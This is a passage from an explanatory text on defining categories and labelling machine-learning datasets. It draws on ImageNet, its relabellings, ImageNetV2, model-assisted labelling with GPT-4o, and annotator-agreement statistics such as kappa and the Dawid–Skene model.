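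A category may also be missing. ImageNet has no class for kayaks, and all the validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks. When Kisel and colleagues gave OpenCLIP the class name "kayak" instead of "canoe", its accuracy on that class rose from 48% to 100%.

Annotators can't resolve conflicts between categories if they see only one category at a time. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) give the example of a feather boa labelled "quill", which looks plausible until "feather boa" appears as an alternative. Guidelines should therefore show each category alongside similar ones.

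If a dataset allows only one label per input, the guidelines also need a rule for choosing between labels when more than one fits. For office documents, the rule might be "a letter that requests payment of a stated amount is an invoice". ImageNet had no such rule, and models learned to reproduce unwritten patterns in how it was labelled. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label "desktop computer" 29.9% of the time, but two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time.

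### Conditions of use

A definition of "cow" doesn't specify where and when a classifier must recognise one. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for safety-critical products. One had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten mentioned a lack of requirements on variety and criteria for completeness.

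*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure for products that need safety certification. Its example is a system that reads railway light signals. The system has to work "day and night", which its builders can specify as a range of light levels or of heights of the sun above the horizon.

Most relevant conditions don't appear in such a requirement. Train drivers know from experience that speed and changes in contrast make signals harder to read, but temperature, which makes no difference to a driver, may affect a machine learning system. To avoid relying on intuition, Picard and colleagues follow the light from the signal to the camera sensor and list everything along the way that could change the image, such as rain, a tilted track or a vibrating camera.

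The results go into a *dataset requirements specification*. It also draws on a general standard of about 50 recommendations, such as keeping the classes in the same proportions as in operation unless there is a reason not to. The specification must ensure three properties:

- **Validity:** every input has the output that the intended function requires.
- **Completeness:** the data represent all foreseeable conditions of operation.
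- **Innocuity:** the data specify nothing but the intended function, or the builders show that anything extra does no harm to safety.

A second document, the *dataset verification plan*, gives a procedure for checking each requirement. To check the sun's height, a program calculates it from the time and place of each picture, sorts the pictures into bands by height, and compares the share in each band with the specification. No band may be off by more than 10%. If the specification requires low sun in 30% of the pictures and the dataset has 12%, the dataset fails. Picard and colleagues insist on writing the plan before anyone collects data, because a check may need information that training doesn't, such as the time of each picture, which might otherwise go unrecorded.

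Innocuity is the hardest of the three to check. No finite dataset can meet it literally, because other rules always fit the same examples, as "cow on grass" does. Builders can more realistically show that anything extra is harmless, but they must first work out which unintended rules a model is likely to learn. Picard and colleagues give no procedure for this, and Delseny and colleagues list it among the unsolved problems of certification.

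### Whether data can serve as the specification

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a training set is always incomplete and may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data may contain too few of them. Successful training doesn't verify anything either, because a model that fits its training set is automatically correct by the standard of that set. They also found that without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, no longer apply, even if engineers can inspect how the program works.

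Delseny and colleagues write that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function, but they expect training data to more often supplement explicit requirements. They conclude that a dataset is part of the specification and must meet the usual standards for a specification, such as correctness, completeness and consistency.

These positions are closer than they sound, because both groups accept that nobody can fully define "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki would use machine learning only for tasks that engineers can't fully specify. They would have engineers program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" by hand, since it can be specified precisely. For pedestrians, they ask for the strongest partial definition available and written requirements for the data, and leave the rest to examples. Delseny and colleagues call the data a specification in order to hold the data to a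 higher standard.

Salay and Czarnecki have a stronger case than Delseny and colleagues on whether a dataset alone could define a category. Delseny and colleagues require the data to be correct, which takes some standard outside the data, even if it is only what the builders would answer when asked. Examples still belong in the guidelines, since ten pictures, each marked as inside or outside the category, may explain "enough to identify the animal" better than another paragraph would.

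### ImageNet relabelled under written rules

ReImageNet, a relabelling of ImageNet's validation images published in August 2026, shows how much a definition can change once people start applying it. Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, including geology specialists and dog and car enthusiasts. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the researchers divided them into 97 groups of related classes. A group typically had about seven classes, but the bird group had 59.

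Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its images, consulted sources such as Wikipedia, and wrote a working definition in a shared table. ImageNet's makers had started from a definition and looked for pictures to match, but the pictures often didn't fit it. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", for example, is supposed to contain spikes of grain, but nearly all its pictures show corn. The team preferred to rename such a class rather than discard its images. This kept the test set largely intact, but the data then partly determined the definition.

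#### Rules that changed midway

The researchers could not write reliable guidelines in advance, although they had expected their earlier analysis of ImageNet's problems to make this possible. They regularly had several annotators label the same images without knowing it. Comparisons of these labels, and questions in the group chat, kept revealing cases that the guidelines didn't cover. The team revised class names and definitions during labelling, then began a second pass through the images already labelled, using the final rules.

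The biggest change was to the rule about which objects to label. At first, annotators had to label every visible object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. In one picture of a balloon, someone who zoomed in could find a minivan and even its wheel, recognisable only from the context. Under the new rule, annotators label only objects that are immediately visible, which the researchers also describe as objects a person notices within five seconds. Annotators no longer have to search the image, but they still differ in what they notice.

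Another recurring problem was whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team decided that toys, drawings and sculptures belong to the class they depict, with a marker called "rendition", which applies to every image of a triceratops. Reflections also belong to the class of the object reflected, with their own marker, whether or not the object itself is in the picture.

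The markers let users of the dataset choose differently, and the choice affects scores. EfficientNetV2, a model trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 88.8% of all the single-class images, 79.0% of the 410 marked as renditions, and 91.2% of the 228 marked as reflections.

Annotators could also answer "Not sure" and suggest candidate classes, which sent the object to the second pass. They were supposed to choose "None of ImageNet classes" only if they had no doubt. Some cases still remained unresolved. For example, white cream on someone's skin could be sunscreen or body paint, and annotators had to guess based on whether the person was at a beach or a festival.

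#### How many of the original labels were wrong

The relabelling sorted the 50,000 images into five groups.

| Valid classes in the image | Original label | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Correct | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One | Wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several | One of the valid classes | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several | None of the valid classes | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | Wrong | 1,886 | 3.8% |

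The share of wrong labels is therefore

(2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886) / 50,000 = 6,036 / 50,000 ≈ 12.1%.

This number depends on the rules. Excluding images that have no valid class would make it 4,150 out of 48,114, or 8.6%. If toys and drawings did not count as examples of a class, up to 410 more single-class images would have no valid class, which could add up to 0.8 percentage points. If every label had to be complete, the 15,279 images whose label names only one of several valid classes would also count, raising the number to 42.6%.

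#### How many images have several labels

Estimates of the share of images with several valid labels vary even more. Volkov and colleagues compare their result with four earlier relabelling efforts, led by Beyer, Northcutt, Shankar and Tsipras. In an earlier, partial version of the project, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to label all objects in 625 of the classes (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*).

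| Study | Images | With several labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 597 | 11.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 7,443 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 3,657 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,156 | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 16,666 | 33.3% |
| Kisel and colleagues, 625 classes | 31,250 | 11,834 | 37.9% |

Differences in procedure explain much of the spread. Beyer and colleagues used computer models to generate candidate labels and showed up to eight at a time to five raters, who were told to answer "yes" only if they were 95% sure. When every model's prediction matched the original label, the researchers kept that label without human review, so about half the images automatically had a single label. About 29% of the images that raters examined had several valid labels.

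Volkov and colleagues attribute their own high figure to starting with a rule to label every visible object. The choice of images also matters, as the 11.0% comes from a small and unusual set. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the original label only 40.2% of the time in that set, compared with 71.3% for the whole validation set.

#### How models' scores changed

With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy on images with at least one valid class rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and that of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL rose from 71.0% to 77.0%. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.3% to 91.4%, so its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 percentage points to 13.7. The gains don't all come from corrected errors, because the new scoring is also more lenient and accepts any of an image's valid classes.

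But on the 2,763 single-class images whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 46.1% and EVA-02 scored 35.6%. This is what we would expect if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's mistakes along with its categories. These images are also hard in general, and no model in the study got even half of them right.

Other test sets reuse ImageNet's classes and can inherit their problems. Volkov and colleagues looked at 33,120 images from ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, on which two models agreed. The models' shared answer differed from the label in 13.4% of these, compared with 4.7% for similar ImageNet photographs. They infer that at least 2,861 of the drawings have wrong labels. This estimate assumes the two models make the same mistake no more often on drawings than on photographs, which is doubtful because models generally did worse on renditions.

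#### Limits of the relabelling

The new labels contain errors of their own. In the partial version of the project, annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them, and in about half of these cases they adopted its answer or added it to theirs. The second pass through the full set was still under way at publication, though the researchers expected only minor changes. Annotators also saw model suggestions as they worked, which may have influenced them. All had a European background, and none was a wildlife expert. Consistent definitions also carry a risk, because a mistake in how the shared table defines a class affects every image of that class.

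Above all, ReImageNet covers only the validation set. The training set has over a million images, collected up to three years earlier. The new definitions describe what the validation images show, which sometimes differs from what the training images show. For instance, most training images labelled "canoe" show real canoes. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong.

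## Collecting and labelling the examples

A dataset contains only the inputs that a search found and labellers then accepted. Both steps can change a category, even when its definition is clear and everyone follows the instructions. ImageNet is the best case to study because its makers described their process and other researchers later repeated parts of it under different conditions.

### How ImageNet's makers built it

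Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that ImageNet aimed to cover most English nouns, so its makers took their categories from WordNet. By 2014 the full collection had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories. But WordNet also includes nouns that no photograph can show, such as "debtor" and "snob", which Luccioni and Crawford (2024) cite in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. When the makers later removed categories of people that were offensive or not visual enough, only 158 of the 2,832 categories of people remained.

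ImageNet-1k began as a random sample of these categories, and its makers removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they dropped others, such as "New Zealand beach", because a new task required marking the object's location in the picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, so 120 of the 1,000 categories are now dog breeds. They also made sure that no category was a subtype of another in WordNet, but later relabellers still found overlaps.

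The makers then sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they created more queries by adding broader terms from the category's definition to its name. For example, "whippet" became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Searching for an object by name tends to return pictures in which it is prominent. In ImageNet-1k, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture on average. When the ImageNet team wanted cluttered scenes for another task, they searched for places instead, such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo", and discarded many pictures in which the object filled more than half the frame. A farmer whose cameras show distant cows would need to search the second way.

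Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then labelled the candidate pictures. They saw a set of pictures with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and had to say whether each picture contained the object, no matter how cluttered the scene or how hidden the object. At least ten workers voted on each picture in a first sample from each category. The makers used these votes to estimate how much agreement the category needed, then collected votes on the remaining pictures until each reached the required confidence. For example, a picture of a Burmese cat might need five voters, and a picture of a cat in general far fewer.

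The makers checked 1,500 of the test pictures by hand and found five errors, so 99.7% of those labels were right. Yet the relabelling project of August 2026 found that 12.1% of the validation labels were wrong. The makers had split one pool of pictures at random into validation and test sets, so the pictures can't explain the difference. The two checks probably applied different standards, because a wrong label can look plausible until similar categories appear beside it.

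### Asking about one label at a time

ImageNet's labelling question was "Does this picture contain a weasel?" rather than "What does this picture show?" Let q be the category whose search found picture x, and let s(x, q) be the share of workers who say yes to q. Simplifying a little, ImageNet's rule was

label(x) = q if s(x, q) ≥ t_q,

where t_q is the level of agreement that the category requires. The rule never compares s(x, q) with the share for any other category. Suppose a search for "tractor" finds a photograph of a cow next to a tractor. If 90% of workers say that it contains a tractor and 99% would say that it contains a cow, it still enters the dataset as "tractor". If a search for "cow" had found the same photograph, it would have entered as "cow".

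The makers used this procedure because asking about all 1,000 categories for each of the 1.28 million training pictures would take 1.28 billion questions, even with one worker per question.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured how the shortcut had affected the labels. They took 10,000 validation pictures, used image models' predictions to find plausible alternative labels, and asked workers the same yes-or-no question about several labels for each picture. For more than 70% of the pictures, workers accepted another label at least half as often as the ImageNet label. For nearly 40%, they accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label.

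The researchers then showed workers the plausible labels together and asked them to label each object and choose the main one. Workers found objects from more than one category in 21.6% of the pictures. In nearly a third of those, the ImageNet label did not name the main object. Models were about ten percentage points less accurate on pictures with several objects. The earlier yes-or-no question had produced more competing labels, partly because workers often accepted two names for the same object, such as two similar breeds of dog.

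Offering labellers more options helps, but they still tend to pick one of the suggested labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, showed reviewers the ImageNet label and one alternative that a model had predicted, and also let them answer "both" or "neither". Crowd workers tended to choose the alternative for images where expert reviewers agreed that neither label fitted.

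Models have the same weakness. Kisel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label 625 ImageNet pictures. It chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the only other options were three random labels, and 74.7% of the time when it could choose from all 1,000 categories. For 36 of these pictures, the relabellers had found a single valid category that differed from the original label. GPT-4o almost always chose the original label when the correct one wasn't among the options, and chose the correct one about half the time when both were.

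Asking people to describe each picture in their own words is too slow for most large datasets, partly because someone has to match their answers to categories, but it works well as a check. A few people can name what they see in several hundred pictures before anyone shows them the proposed labels. If they rarely name the proposed category, the labels reflect what the search engine returned more than what people see.

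### How much agreement to require

The level of agreement required among workers also changes which pictures a category contains. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period. At least ten workers judged each picture, in grids of 48 that also included pictures from the original validation set. The share of workers who accepted a picture is its selection frequency, which is s(x, q) in the notation above. For each category, they chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original pictures.

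Models did much worse on the new pictures, with accuracy 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old validation set. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The results closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

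so a model at 60% would fall by 13.6 points and a model at 80% by 11.4.

The researchers also made two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates, and removed incorrect pictures from all three by hand.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Same selection frequencies as the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
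| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points among test sets whose labels were all supposed to be correct, more than it varied among all the models newer than AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the field's rapid progress. Requiring near-unanimous votes in effect narrows "cow" to "cow that almost everybody recognises at once". That may suit some uses, but a classifier for farm cameras will also have to classify cows like those that some workers missed.

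#### Chance in the votes

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that matching the selection frequencies failed to make the new pictures about as hard as the old ones, because ten votes are a noisy measurement. The paper compares the problem to matching fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 will also land heads every time. It matches the rigged coins on those flips, but it probably won't on the next ten.

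ImageNet's pictures had already passed a vote, while the Flickr candidates had not. A candidate that matched a good ImageNet picture on ten votes was therefore more likely to have been lucky. In a simplified model of the process, the selection frequencies of the chosen pictures follow the mixture

n/(n + α + β) × intended distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × unfiltered distribution,

where n is the number of votes per picture, and α and β describe how widely the candidates' true frequencies vary. If α and β are both 2, ten votes give a mixture that is 71% intended and 29% unfiltered. Forty votes raise the intended part to 91%.

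Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh votes for each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new ones were harder to recognise. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Anyone who selects examples by vote should measure agreement again with fresh votes, because the votes used for selection make the chosen examples look clearer than they are.

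#### Pictures with several objects

A later explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the new test set has more pictures with several valid labels. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models and found several valid labels in about 48% of the new pictures but only 16% of the old ones. When they counted any valid label as correct, the drop shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point. They conclude that the drop came largely from scoring models against a single label.

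This conclusion is too strong, because the two sets of labels came from different procedures. Beyer and colleagues labelled the old pictures, automatically keeping a single label for about half of them. The labels for the new pictures came from a separate project, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). Shankar and colleagues examined 1,000 pictures from each set themselves and found a much smaller difference, with several valid labels in 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new ones. In the 2026 relabelling, 33.3% of the old pictures had several labels, about twice the 16% that Anzaku and colleagues used.

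If the new pictures had more complete labels than the old ones, they would be scored more leniently, which would shrink the gap even if the two sets of pictures were alike. Additional objects therefore explain some of the drop, but probably much less than the comparison suggests. The evidence for noisy votes is stronger because Engstrom and colleagues measured old and new pictures in the same grids.

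Label problems and real difficulty also occur together. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested other models on ImageNetV2 pictures that a set of classifiers had failed on. These models got 23% of them right, compared with 72% of all the pictures. Accuracy was 45% on the failed pictures whose labels the researchers could verify. Bad labels had made the failed pictures look harder than they were, but even the correctly labelled ones were unusually hard.

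### Choosing who labels

Dataset builders can use crowd workers, trained staff, subject experts, AI models or a combination of these. Prices change quickly and vary by task, but the work each option requires is easier to compare.

| Labeller | Where the cost lies | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Several votes per example, and checks on the workers | Accept any plausible label; seldom reject all the options |
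| Trained staff | Recruitment, training, and repeated passes when the rules change | Miss distinctions that take specialist knowledge; share any mistake in the guidelines |
| Subject experts | Scarce specialist time | May use their profession's definition instead of the task's |
| Language or vision models | Little work per example, but people must label a sample to check them | Repeat one mistake across a whole category; answers vary with the options and the other inputs in a request |

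Having experts label every example would take too long for some large datasets. The expert reviewers in the study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller spent an average of 67 seconds per picture, although they only had to choose among four answers. At that speed, reviewing each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures once would take about 930 hours. The training set would take about 23,800 hours, or 13 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year.

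A common compromise is to use a model to find examples for people to recheck. Kisel and colleagues tested this in March 2026, after trained annotators had relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures. They had annotators review again the 2,972 pictures for which the first annotators had rejected the original label but found at least one other. For each picture, the reviewers saw four suggestions in random order, without their sources: the original label, the first annotators' labels, and the answers of GPT-4o and a second model.

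GPT-4o had given a valid answer that conflicted with the first annotators' labels in about 1,500 of these pictures. The reviewers adopted its answer or combined it with the existing labels in 52.6% of the disputed pictures with one label and 49.5% of those with several. The first annotators' label was completely wrong in 50.6% of the disputed pictures with one label.

The model was therefore very useful for finding mistakes made by trained people. The study does not show that it labels as well as they do, because the disputed pictures were less than 5% of the total and came from the hardest part of the set. Showing reviewers four suggestions may also have discouraged them from thinking of a fifth.

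### Relabelling ImageNet's training set by machine

Relabelling ImageNet's training set by hand is too expensive, so researchers have tried to do it automatically. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that an earlier attempt, which used a strong classifier to label small areas of each picture, brought only small improvements. In *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, published in March 2026, Chen, Harun and Kanan automatically give each training picture a list of categories and mark where each object is.

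Their program first finds regions that look like separate objects, without using any labels. It then keeps only the regions that the earlier area labels link strongly to the picture's original label. The researchers trained a small classifier to name these regions, then applied it to every region in all 1.28 million pictures. Each category's score for a picture is the highest probability the classifier gave that category in any region. If one region is a cat with probability 0.85 and another is a dog with 0.72, the picture's new label is "0.85 cat, 0.72 dog". Finally, the program raises the original label's score to 1. More than 20% of the training pictures received several confident labels.

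The researchers compared the method's output with human judgement on 250 validation pictures. Beyer and colleagues had assigned no category to 3,163 pictures, but the researchers estimated that 64% of these do fit one, and that the method found it in over 90% of those cases.

They then trained five networks from scratch, once with the original labels and once with the new ones. The table shows how each network's scores changed with the new labels, in percentage points. The first three columns show accuracy. The last shows how well the network ranks the correct labels after further training on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each.

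| Network | Original validation labels | Beyer and colleagues' labels | ImageNetV2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| ResNet-101 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| ViT-small | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +4.2 |
| ViT-base | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| ViT-large | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.6 |

Training on the new labels improved every network's score on the tests that accept several labels, but the two largest networks did slightly worse on the original validation labels. One likely reason is that scoring well on those labels depends partly on guessing which search found the picture, and the new training labels make that guess harder. A dataset builder who checked only the original validation score might have rejected the better labels.

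The gains are modest for such a large change, and the method can't correct every labelling error. Its region classifier learned what each category looks like from the original labels, so it can add a missing "minivan" label to a picture of a dog, but it can't detect when most pictures in a category show something else. It also gives each region only one label, which causes errors when two categories apply to the same object, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop".

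### When a model writes its own concept into the labels

A model that labels data uses a version of the category that it learned from other data. If that version differs from the intended one, the model will make the same mistake on similar examples, and a classifier trained on those labels can learn the mistake as part of the category.

Chen and colleagues had to work around one such mistake. When they gave regions of a guinea pig picture to EVA-02, a strong model trained on ImageNet's own labels, it predicted "guinea pig" for three different regions with confidences of 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. Such models often repeat the picture's main label even for the background, so labelling regions with EVA-02 would have applied the original label to the whole picture.

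Another case in Kisel and colleagues' study shows how a good average can hide this kind of error. They had an expert's labels for 159 pictures of four similar animals. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Expert's label | Pictures | Original label agrees | GPT-4o agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| Mink | 40 | 34 | 38 |
| Polecat | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Domestic ferret | 65 | 40 | 65 |
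| Total | 159 | 112 | 134 |

GPT-4o's labels matched the expert's on 84% of the pictures, compared with 70% for the original labels. But 23 of GPT-4o's 25 errors were on polecats, whereas the errors in the original labels affected all four animals. In a training set labelled by GPT-4o, most polecats would be mislabelled.

Asking a second model of the same type would not have revealed the problem. Three other language models that accept images recognised only one polecat in total. EVA-02 recognised 23 of the 28, perhaps because it had trained on ImageNet's own polecat pictures. The best models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and may recognise polecats better, but they may still do as badly on a builder's own category.

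The label a model gives a picture can also depend on the other pictures in the request. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten pictures at a time. When all ten came from the same ImageNet category, it often gave them all the same label. Its agreement with the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, but its accuracy under the corrected labels rose only from 80.8% to 84.6%. Builders often store collected pictures in folders named after the search term, and if they send the pictures folder by folder, the model may return that term as the label. Shuffling the pictures first avoids this.

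Models also sometimes give answers outside the list of categories. GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of all pictures, and for 16.4% of those that contained no valid category. It once answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet category. Replacing such answers with the closest category on the list raised the measured accuracy, but a builder should read them first, because they can reveal a category missing from the list.

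A labelling model can also pass on useful information. Anzaku and colleagues tested how well models recognise several objects in artificial collages. One model, VOLO, ranked 56th by ordinary accuracy but third on the collages. Its developers had trained it with labels that another network produced for small patches of each picture. Anzaku and colleagues present this training only as a possible explanation, since the models differed in other ways too.

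If the same model labels both the training data and the test data, its mistakes won't lower the test score. Finding those mistakes requires labels from people who have not seen the model's answers, and enough of these labels in each category. A random sample of 1,000 pictures from 1,000 equally large categories contains about one picture per category, which is enough to estimate the overall error rate but not to notice a category as badly labelled as the polecats. Labelling ten pictures per category would take about 186 hours at 67 seconds each, and in a category like that, about eight of the ten would turn out to be mislabelled. The builder should sample these pictures by the search term that found them, because a sample of the pictures that GPT-4o labelled "polecat" would leave out the polecats it had missed.

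## Dealing with labels that people dispute or cannot establish

A label is easy to check only if people can tell what the right answer is. Competent people disagree about whether a post is hateful, and nobody can directly observe whether an AI system intends to deceive. The usual procedure is to have several people label the same examples independently, measure how often they agree, and settle disagreements by a vote or a discussion. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) traces this procedure to the social sciences. A vote gives every example a label, but the label doesn't show why people disagreed.

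### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired annotator clicks "not cow" on an obvious cow | Asking the same person again |
| Unclear guidelines | One annotator counts a tail at the edge of the frame and another doesn't | Adding a rule |
| Missing information | A dark shape at night could be a cow or a horse | Showing the next picture from the same camera |
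| A real difference about the concept | Two people disagree about whether a joke is hateful | Choosing one view, or recording both |

The last cause is easy to confuse with unclear guidelines, because a new rule makes the labels more uniform in both cases. But annotators react to the rule differently. Those who only wanted to know what to do about tails will accept either answer, while someone who finds a joke hateful will still find it hateful after labelling it "not hateful" as instructed.

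Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express part of this as an equation. Let Y_ijt be the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t, treated as a number. Then

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the true label, β_j is error caused by the item itself, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ_ijt is a momentary slip. If someone marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next, that is a slip. If one annotator twice accepts a claim that vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures and another twice rejects it, the difference is stable, and in this example it comes from medical knowledge. Asking again therefore separates slips from stable differences, but a stable difference can still be an error.

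Averaging many labels of one item cancels out random slips, and also the annotators' individual tendencies if these point in different directions. This leaves μ_j + β_j, the item's true value plus the error that annotators share on it. More labels from similar people can't separate these two terms, so an item that misleads nearly everyone looks the same as an item they all got right.

Asking annotators for reasons as well as labels gives better evidence of whether a disputed label is a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels, which produced 1,933 pairs of label and explanation. In a second round, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote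 it. If an annotator rejects their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If the others accept an explanation for a label they hadn't chosen, the item probably allows more than one answer.

Even careful annotators can disagree about an item that has only one right answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports on sentences that leave an activity unstated, such as "she began the book". Annotators disagreed because it was hard to imagine a different scenario. Usually only one label was correct, so recording every answer as a legitimate view would have preserved errors.

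### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two people who label at random will agree some of the time, and often if one category is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share expected if the annotators had used each label as often as they did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

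Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 pictures. Both say "cow" for 10 and "not cow" for 80, and each says "cow" alone for another 5. They agree on 90%. Each of them used "cow" for 15% of the pictures, so

P_e = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

If they had agreed on 45 cows and 45 pictures without cows, with the same ten disagreements, P_e would be 0.5 and kappa 0.80. The same 90% agreement can therefore give quite different kappas, so comparing kappas between two datasets is misleading unless their categories are about equally common. This version for two annotators is called Cohen's kappa. Fleiss's kappa handles larger groups by averaging agreement over all pairs of annotators and calculating P_e from their pooled labels.

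Kappa measures consistency, not correctness. Three annotators who all label every calf "not cow" and make no other mistakes have a kappa of 1.

### Estimating the true labels from the disagreements

A majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates each annotator's error rates together with the true labels. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each annotator departs from them in each category. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each label is, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. For the cow task, the second step is

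P(cow | labels) ∝ π × (the product, over annotators, of the chance that each gives their label to a cow),

where π is the share of pictures that show cows. The same formula for "not cow" gives the other side of the comparison.

Let annotator A be right 95% of the time and annotators B and C 60% of the time, on cows and other pictures alike, and let half the pictures show cows. A says "cow" and the other two say "not cow". The two possibilities compare as

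0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152 for "cow"

0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018 for "not cow",

so the probability of a cow is 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%, and A outweighs the majority.

The model can find out that A is the reliable one without knowing a single true label. In this example A agrees with B 59% of the time and with C 59% of the time, but B and C agree with each other only 52% of the time. If two annotators have accuracies a and b and err independently, then

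2 × (share of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The three pairs give 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04. Therefore (2a − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81 for annotator A, and a = 0.95 if A does better than guessing.

#### When annotators share a mistake

This calculation depends on the annotators making their mistakes independently, given the true label. Suppose a collection has 400 pictures of adult cows, 100 of calves, and 500 of neither, and the written definition of "cow" includes calves. Annotator A labels everything correctly. B and C are just as careful, but both believe a calf is not a cow.

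B and C miss the same 100 of the 500 cows and calves and never disagree. If each had missed 20% independently, they would both have missed about 20 pictures and disagreed on about 160. The Dawid–Skene model therefore fits the labels best by treating calves as "not cow". In that solution, B and C make no errors, and A, the only annotator who followed the definition, appears to be the worst, wrongly reporting a cow in 100 of the 600 "not cow" pictures, or 17%.

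Hiring more annotators who share the belief would make the wrong answer look more certain. Chew and colleagues mention an extension called GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is. But GLAD assumes that answers get closer to random guesses as items get harder, so it can't represent an item that most people confidently get wrong. Many automatic checks also fail to detect systematic errors. The builder needs some labels from outside the group, ideally from whoever wrote the definition, and enough of them that some are for calves.

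### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

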